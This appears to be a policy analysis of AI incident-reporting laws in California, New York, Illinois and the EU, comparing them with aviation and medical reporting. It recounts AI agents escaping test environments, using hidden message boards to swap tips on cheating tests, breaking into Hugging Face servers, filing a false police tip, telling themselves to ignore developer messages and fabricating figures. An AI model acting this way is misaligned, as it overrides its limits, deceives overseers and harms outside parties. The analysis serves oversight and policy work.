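| California, SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, any appropriate authority, such as the police | $1 million per violation |
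| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did; 24 hours as in California | Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Closely follows California | 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
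| EU Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Similar harms caused by a "high-risk" AI system, but with no separate entry for cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread violation of rights | National authorities | Set by member states |

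Under New York's standard of reasonable belief, the reporting clock can start before anyone has confirmed an incident, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois uses the same standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as converging on a common model. Their similar definitions make compliance easier, but a gap in California's definition is likely to recur in the other two.

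Under the American laws, a developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if it injures even one person. An escaped model that damages only computers does not trigger this requirement. News reports often say that the laws apply only when an incident puts 50 people in danger, but that figure comes from the definition of catastrophic risk, which governs two other reporting triggers.

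Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but California can fine only large developers for failing to do so, as Kodama and Chen show by quoting the statute. The state's ban on false statements has the same gap.

The two European rules cover different companies. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for companies that have signed it. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and will have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

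### When a federal report can replace a state one

All three states let a developer satisfy the reporting duty by following a federal rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency first has to decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own rule. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal version. Failing to follow it violates state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits.

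No state can use these provisions yet because no federal rule is close enough. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that includes incident reports, might provide such a rule if it passed and left the state laws in place.

The arrangement would spare companies from writing the same report several times. It may also weaken the case that a federal law implicitly overrides state laws. However, SB 53 does not require that reports filed under the federal rule also go to California, so the state could stop hearing about incidents at companies based there. California should make sure it will receive copies before accepting a federal rule.

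### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents were taking a difficult test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They got out of the test environment, looked for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred it might have them. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
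|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide that the test can continue |
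| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out the internal service; OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes testing; the agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access over the next few days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
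| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the June alert. It also reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private material. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data, and there were no reported injuries.

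OpenAI had much of the information it needed by the end of May. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. The company has since admitted that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

### Did anyone have to report it?

The attack fell far short of California's threshold for catastrophic harm, and no theft or alteration of OpenAI's model weights injured anyone. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but under SB 53 that counts only if it causes death or injury. The remaining trigger is deception, which requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents used hidden channels and got round OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but a model can evade a barrier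 without deceiving anyone. The law also excludes tests designed to bring out deception, though that exclusion probably would not have applied because this was a test of hacking.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who now wants to amend the law, says it is unclear whether it did. The state's reading is reasonable, but it means a company could have kept this incident secret without breaking SB 53.

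The New York and Illinois laws would have produced the same result had they been in force, because their shorter deadlines apply to the same kinds of incident. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

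The European Code fits the incident much better. A "serious cybersecurity breach" is reportable even if it injures nobody, and the company has five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. Counted from 20 July, a report would have been due on 25 July. The duty may not have applied, because the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the AI Act exempts much research done before a model goes on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not just a research prototype, also took part. Either way, the AI Office could not impose fines until August. Article 73 would not have applied, because a general-purpose model taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system under the Act.

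An aviation-style list would clearly have required a report if it had included a model getting out of its test environment. The FDA's test would have taken more thought to apply, but it probably would have required one too. Booth notes that the consequences could have been much worse if the agents had behaved the same way inside a hospital or a power grid.

### When the clock should start

If the law had covered the incident, the date of the first report would have depended on what counted as discovery. OpenAI says only that its team's first observation was in late May, so the table uses May 31.

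| Time allowed | Clock starts 31 May (first observation) | Clock starts 27 June (first alert) | Clock starts 20 July (link to the attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois | 3 June | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days, as in the EU Code for cybersecurity breaches | 5 June | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days, as in California | 15 June | 12 July | 4 August |
| 30 days, as for US medical devices | 30 June | 27 July | 19 August |

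In this case, the date the clock starts matters more than the choice between 15 days and 72 hours, which legislators have argued about a good deal. The break-in began on 11 July. If the clock had started at the end of May, even the slowest deadline would have fallen before the break-in, whereas with a start on 20 July even the fastest would have fallen 12 days after it began.

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, but the law does not specify who in the company has to discover it. The FDA is stricter with device manufacturers. For an ordinary 30-day report, it considers a manufacturer aware as soon as any employee learns of a reportable event. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from excusing a late report by arguing that its engineers knew but its managers did not, and would give it a good reason to make sure engineers tell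 managers.

An early report might not have prevented the attack. At the start of June, OpenAI could have described some notes on an internal service and some unauthorised internet access. An official with no experience of AI agents might have filed the report and done nothing, much as OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert. But to write the report, somebody would have had to put the two observations together and show them to a senior person, which did not happen until after the attack.

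### What the first and later reports should contain

A developer that must report within three days will not yet understand the failure. Wei and Heim therefore suggest reporting severe incidents in phases, with a quick notice followed by the results of an investigation.

California requires little in the first report. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the state's form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to.

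The European Code is much better on this point. A company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures.

OpenAI's disclosures show how much a first report can leave out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said that its security team had discovered the activity. A week later it added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. It did not describe the warning signs from May and June until its technical report of 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. Those signs are probably the most useful part for other developers. SB 53 would have allowed a company to stop reporting after the first account, but the Code would have required an update by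 18 August.

OpenAI provided the August report without being asked, but CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company that month asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A duty to file follow-up reports would have made much of this unnecessary.

A first report should also help the recipient decide whether to act immediately. Besides California's four items, it should include the model's version, whether the model is still running, which outsiders it has affected, and what the developer has done to contain it. A company should know these facts within 72 hours, even if it cannot explain them.

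The developer should also have to warn the victims. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, calculates that Hugging Face waited ten days to find out. During that time, its engineers were investigating an attacker that OpenAI could have identified and shut down. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state, but not to the company or person its model has harmed.

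### A false tip to the police

Another case from July shows why a deadline that starts at discovery may not be enough. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to October articles in *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage.

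Anthropic had published a wider review on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

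None of the laws in the table would clearly have required a report about the false tip. It injured nobody, and submitting a form on a public website is unlikely to count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The FDA's test might require a report, because the same behaviour could plausibly lead to a death if a more convincing tip sent armed officers to an innocent person's home.

Even a perfect trigger would not have produced a fast report, because Anthropic did not know about the tip. If the reporting deadline runs only from discovery, a developer that rarely checks its records will find fewer failures and can report them later. The law should therefore also set a deadline for checking records. For example, it could require developers to review the records of any test with live internet access within seven days. They can use other models to do most of the reading, much as OpenAI did when it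 found its agents' misconduct in old records.

### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

Companies had seen smaller failures of the same kind before July. Booth reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Mythos model gained unauthorised access earlier in the year. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher. OpenAI had shut down another internal model after it got out of its isolated environment. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while". If each company had been able to read about the others' failures, it might have tested its own barriers sooner.

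In other industries, near misses are much more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. A system that collects only reports of harm therefore misses most of the evidence about what causes accidents.

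One objection is that an authority could receive more reports than it can read. Suppose ten developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and an agent tries to get round a restriction in one task out of 10,000. The authority would receive 1,000 reports a day, or 365,000 a year. If each took an hour to read, it would need about 230 full-time analysts. Important reports would get lost among trivial ones, and developers might spend more time reporting faults than fixing them.

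A narrower trigger makes the number of reports manageable. If developers had to report only those attempts that affected a system outside their control, and one in 1,000 did, the authority would receive 365 reports a year, and one analyst could spend about four hours on each. The real number today may be lower still. Companies disclosed dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents in the months up to December 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), and California's emergency office could easily read that many reports.

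Developers could submit the remaining attempts as quarterly counts, broken down by model and type of behaviour. A rising rate of blocked attempts is a warning, even if a single attempt means little. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run. A table of counts would have shown this increase before the attack.

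Summary reports can hide failures from the public, as they did with medical devices in the US. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and for a long time it let some manufacturers report familiar problems in bulk. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million of these incidents since 2016 had gone into a database that the public could not see. They included thousands of surgical stapler malfunctions, so staplers looked much safer in the public records than they were. The FDA then closed the programme and released the data. An AI authority that accepts summaries should publish the totals from the start.

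The wording of the trigger needs as much care as its breadth. Some American states required companies to report stolen personal data unless it was encrypted. Companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite research in which states that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Similarly, when American rules on vehicle defects were vague, car makers denied that faults were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the faults it had disputed.

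SB 53 has phrases that invite the same treatment, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company can always argue about whether a risk is material. It has much less room to argue about whether its model used somebody else's server without permission. The law could define three tiers in this concrete way:

- **Within 24 hours:** the model has caused, or may soon cause, death or serious injury, or it is still acting outside the developer's control.
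- **Within 72 hours:** the model affected an outsider's system without permission, got out of its test environment, or disabled monitoring, even if it did no harm.
- **Every quarter:** counts of attempts that the developer's safeguards stopped.

The escape in late May would have belonged in the second tier, and the false police tip in at least the second. An unlisted fault in the middle tier would still be reportable if it met the FDA's test. The authority should be able to revise the list without new legislation, because agents will fail in ways that are not on it.

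### California's plans to widen its law

In the week of 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would substantially rewrite SB 53. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it and wants to lower the threshold at which companies must write safety plans and report incidents.

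The lower threshold for catastrophic risk would not on its own have covered the Hugging Face attack, which caused no known deaths or injuries, but the duty to disclose loss of control would have. Legislators will have to decide whether that duty also covers earlier failures, such as the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

The bill cannot move forward until the legislature returns in January. Starting that month, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report yearly on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the state keeps to its reading of the law, the first report would not have to include the Hugging Face attack.

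## Getting developers and staff to report honestly

Even if California widens its list of reportable failures, the state will still depend on developers to report them. Unlike an air crash, which leaves wreckage and witnesses, an AI agent's escape from a test may leave traces only in the developer's records, and a regulator cannot fine a company for hiding a failure that nobody outside the company knows about.

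### The German wiki

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German website, as a message board to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the open web.

OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it secret during the fallout from the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The denial that Nolan reports covered only pressure from the company's lawyers. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI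 whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

OpenAI gave a more innocent explanation in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE. It said it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as system cards. (Misalignment is an AI system's failure to follow human intentions.) The Hugging Face attack had breached two companies' security, so OpenAI handled and disclosed it as a security incident.

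No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. In Europe, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the incident, but would not say when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the European Code sets no deadline for reporting this kind of event. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, European law obtained information that Congress could not get by asking, but if it arrived afterwards, the credit belongs to journalists.

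### When silence is cheaper

A company that thinks only about money will report a failure if

q × P > C

where q is the chance that someone exposes the failure anyway, P is the penalty for hiding it, and C is the cost of reporting it. Suppose reporting costs a developer $5 million in staff time, delayed work and lost customers. A first violation of any of the three state laws carries a fine of at most $1 million. Even if exposure were certain, hiding the failure would cost $1 million and reporting it would cost $5 million. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can charge for later violations would not be enough either.

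This assumes that a developer that keeps quiet never bears the $5 million cost. If the failure came out, the developer would probably bear some of it anyway, such as the lost customers. If it bore all of it, hiding would cost q × $6 million, and reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above five in six, or about 83%, and few hidden failures are that likely to come out.

The next table returns to the simpler assumption and shows three ways to change the developer's choice. A legislature could raise the fine to $30 million. It could keep reports confidential, which might cut the cost of reporting to $500,000. Or it could protect whistleblowers, which might raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 60%. All the figures except the $1 million fine are illustrative.

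| Change | Chance of exposure | Penalty for hiding | Expected penalty | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | $5 million | Hide |
| Larger fine | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | $5 million | Hide |
| Confidentiality | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | Hide |
| Whistleblowers | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million | $5 million | Hide |
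| Larger fine and confidentiality | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | $0.5 million | Report |
| Larger fine and whistleblowers | 60% | $30 million | $18 million | $5 million | Report |
| Confidentiality and whistleblowers | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | Report, narrowly |

With these numbers, any two of the changes together are enough, but one alone is not. A fine would have to exceed $50 million to be enough on its own at a 10% chance of exposure. The maximum European fine exceeds that for any company with worldwide turnover above about $1.7 billion.

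The fine has to punish hiding the failure. If the state also fined the developer $30 million for the failure itself, reporting it would cost the developer $35 million. Hiding it would carry a 10% chance of paying both fines, or $6 million on average, so the extra fine would give the developer more reason to hide the failure. American aviation regulators dealt with this problem half a century ago by being lenient with people who reported their own mistakes.

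### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

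The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following year. As NASA's *ASRS* recounts, the agency soon recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the body that could punish them. It therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describe how it works:

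1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened on a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. Two experts read the report within three days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
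3. If any other report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA and others who can act.
4. NASA can use the strip to ask the reporter for more detail. It then stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify a person or company. Many of the reports then go into a database that anyone can search.

A pilot who has broken a rule can use the stamped strip to avoid a penalty. The FAA may learn of the violation from another source, such as a controller, and may still put it on record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot filed the report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot to be unqualified, and the pilot must have had no other violation on record in the previous five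 years. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports as evidence in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

Corrie's *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says that reports to the system rose from about 3,000 a year at first to 32,000 by 1997. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that the system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Most reports are therefore useful mainly in bulk, when analysts can see that crews keep making the same mistake at the same airport.

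It is harder to show that the system prevents accidents. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical stages of flight, and to the equipment that warns pilots of possible collisions. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots, found that confidential reporting helped airlines learn from incidents, but that they learned less from incidents caused by poor decisions. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) credits the system with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved in those years, so the fall is weak evidence for the effect of reporting alone. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".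 The case for the system is still fairly strong, but it rests on the hazards the reports have demonstrably brought to light.

### Why medicine misses most harm

Doctors can also report problems voluntarily, but this has worked much less well. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed studies that compared the reactions doctors and others had reported with those that researchers found through intensive searches. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. At that rate, a regulator that receives 60 reports of a side effect should suspect about 1,000 cases. Severe reactions are not reliably reported more often. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites under-reporting of up to 96% for toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal skin reaction.

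Hospitals do little better with their internal systems. The US health department's inspector general took a national sample of older and disabled patients who left hospital in October 2008, identified the harm they had suffered, and asked the hospitals for their incident reports. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that the systems had captured only 14% of harmful events. Hospital administrators said staff had not considered another 61% reportable. Staff usually reported events like the remaining 25%, but had not reported these. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, staff reported just two of the 18 most serious events, which caused permanent disability or death.

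A later study of patients from October 2018 found that hospitals had missed 49% of harmful events, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes harm that hospitals found by other methods. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* attributes most of the captured events to two of those methods, with 54% found through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Hospitals were still no better at catching severe harm than temporary harm.

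In US healthcare, neither compulsory reporting nor confidentiality has solved the problem. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share safety reports with outside organisations under legal privilege, which keeps most of this material out of lawsuits. HHS OIG concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that this programme "has fallen short" as a means of national learning.

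Pilots have some incentives to report that doctors lack. A pilot who reports gets a waiver and may meet the same hazard again. A busy doctor gains nothing from the paperwork and may not know that the event should be reported. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to what health workers know and believe about reporting. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that even in aviation people report only if they expect a meaningful response. The contrast with medicine may also be smaller than it looks. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so ten thousand a month could still be a small share of what goes wrong in aviation.

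AI developers should expect some incidents to go unreported because staff do not recognize them as reportable, and others because people conceal them. Hospital staff did not consider most of the harm they failed to report to be reportable, and OpenAI treated the wiki incident the same way when it classed it as research. A concrete list of reportable events would help, as would regular searches of the agents' logs, which do not depend on an engineer noticing something and filling in a form.

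### Protecting staff who speak up

Searching the logs will not help if managers hide what they find, and an employee is then usually the best hope of exposing it. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) records that current and former OpenAI staff called for whistleblower protections in open letters that year. Ordinary protections mostly cover people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried the staff was legal.

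California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for taking a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to address it, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors of the reports every quarter. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and offers anonymous reporting channels.

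These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly.

An OpenAI engineer who reported the wiki incident to the attorney general would have had trouble meeting either condition. The agents hurt nobody, and on California's reading of its law the company had no duty to report. The employees who spoke to Reuters had even less protection, because these provisions do not cover disclosures to the press. Because the definition of an incident leaves out cases like this one, the protection for people who might reveal them has the same gap. Lawmakers could close it by protecting any worker, including contractors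 and outside testers, who reasonably believes that a model has acted outside its developer's control.

European law is broader in that it protects some workers who go public. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects them if the authorities fail to act on a report within three months, or six in some cases, or if the danger is imminent. But most staff at the leading developers work in the United States, where a European right would be hard to enforce.

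Legal protection also leaves the employee with a financial risk. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if dismissed, and sees a one in five chance of being dismissed for speaking up despite the law. The expected cost of speaking up is $400,000, before counting future salary. American securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of a $1 million AI fine would be at most $300,000, so the engineer would still lose on average, but even 10% of a $30 million fine would be $3 million.

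Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of large frauds in American health care, where they can often claim part of the money the government recovers. In other industries the figure was 14%. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. A reward may also tempt someone to wait while a violation grows. An AI law could reduce that temptation by paying less to anyone who delayed.

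### OpenAI's new process

On 16 September, twelve days after the first Reuters story, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). OpenAI found 27 summaries of earlier work in which an unreleased model had instructed itself to ignore messages from its developer. Another model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. The oldest incident happened the previous October, about eleven months before the public learned of it.

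OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI says it will publish simple cases within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure policy goes well beyond American law. It covers failures that hurt nobody, sets short deadlines and calls for reports to the public as well as to an official. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no explicit standard for disclosure.

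The new procedure might not have brought the wiki incident to light any sooner. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally go on a slower track, and the wiki belonged to a third party. Some delay is reasonable while a victim secures its systems, but OpenAI could tell the victim and the regulator at once and publish the details later. The appeal is also weak, because it ends with the company's own leaders. If executives did press staff to keep quiet in the summer, the procedure would send the next dispute back to them. An overruled employee should be able to take the case to a regulator, with legal protection. The procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI can drop it when disclosure hurts its business.

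### Separating reports from punishment

Current AI laws keep incident reports confidential, as the aviation system does, but they don't include the waiver. Nothing in SB 53 stops California's attorney general from using a developer's confidential incident report to seek a fine. Illinois will be worse in this respect, because its attorney general will both receive the reports and enforce the law. This matters most when a developer discovers that it has broken its own safety framework, because reporting it would mean admitting a violation that the state would probably never have found.

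A legislature could create a separate channel for near misses, run by a technical body with no power to fine anyone. This body would accept reports from companies and individual staff, remove the names and warn other developers. Compulsory reports of serious incidents would still go to the regulator. If a company reported an unintended near miss on time, the regulator could require a fix but not penalize the company.

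Removing names would protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. One near miss among thousands of flights a day is easy to disguise, but perhaps ten companies train frontier models, and a description of agents exchanging notes through an internal file service would have identified OpenAI. Gupta and colleagues propose an incident database for AI in finance that hides dates and gives figures only as percentages. Their test on 2,999 synthetic incidents shows that analysts could find patterns in such data, but not that real companies would trust the database. For frontier AI, hiding dates would also make it harder to see whether an early warning could have prevented a later failure. Companies would therefore have to rely mainly on the legal waiver for protection. Individual engineers could still benefit from anonymity, unless only two or three people knew about the failure.

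The obvious objection is that a waiver lets guilty companies escape punishment by confessing. Aviation's exclusions answer much of this. They can be quite strict: Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but still did not count as inadvertent. If an AI law adopted the ten-day limit and similar exclusions, and fined companies for losing control of their agents, it would treat some familiar cases this way:

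| Case | Waiver? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers find agents trading notes on an internal service, and the company reports it within ten days | Yes | Nobody intended it and no outsider suffered |
| Staff see an alert, let the test continue and report it three weeks later | No | The report is late, and continuing was a choice |
| Agents break into another company's servers | No | Harm to outsiders is the equivalent of an accident |
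| Agents take over an outside website, and the company says nothing for weeks | No | The report is late, and an outsider was affected |
| A manager alters a test result before reporting it | No | The act was deliberate |

The waiver would thus have covered OpenAI's early warning signs and left the company liable for the attack itself.

The objection is harder to answer for companies than for pilots, because a careless pilot risks dying in the crash, while a careless company may save money. Suppose better isolation for test agents costs $20 million a year and would prevent ten escapes. If each escape brings a $3 million fine, the company saves $10 million by paying for the isolation. If reporting an escape exempts the company from the fine, it saves $20 million by going without the isolation and reporting every escape.

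The waiver for companies should therefore be narrower than the one for pilots. It should cover the first failure of a given kind and lapse if the company does not fix the cause by an agreed date. It should not affect victims' claims or stop the regulator from using evidence it finds elsewhere. Staff can safely be given more generous protection. An engineer who reports a mistake within ten days should stay protected even if the company has lost its waiver, because the engineer does not decide how much to spend on isolation and may be the only person willing to report the next escape.

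## Investigating failures and putting the lessons into standards

A company that honestly reports an incident to an authority may not know why it happened, or may not want to say. In aviation, investigators who neither build the aircraft nor write the rules look for the cause. The main inquiries into AI failures in 2026 had no such investigators, and in each one the organisation whose test had gone wrong decided who could examine the evidence.

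### How an air accident inquiry works

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the investigation. The board has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, which is part of that department, without criticising its own employer. Federal law lets it inspect property, take wreckage and records, and subpoena witnesses.

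The board gets much of its expertise from organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, which it invites to join an inquiry as "parties". The FAA takes part by right. Parties supply engineers and facts but have no vote on the cause, and the board excludes lawyers and insurers. Parties must also keep the evidence confidential. When a Boeing executive discussed the Alaska case with reporters in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to its investigative records.

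Within about a month, the investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The board then asked why the factory had let this happen, instead of looking for a worker to blame. In June 2025 it named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers as the probable cause, and the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. To keep witnesses candid, the law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the underlying facts remain available.

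The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the accident, so investigators lost an important record. The board had recommended 25-hour recorders since 2018, and Congress required them four months after the accident.

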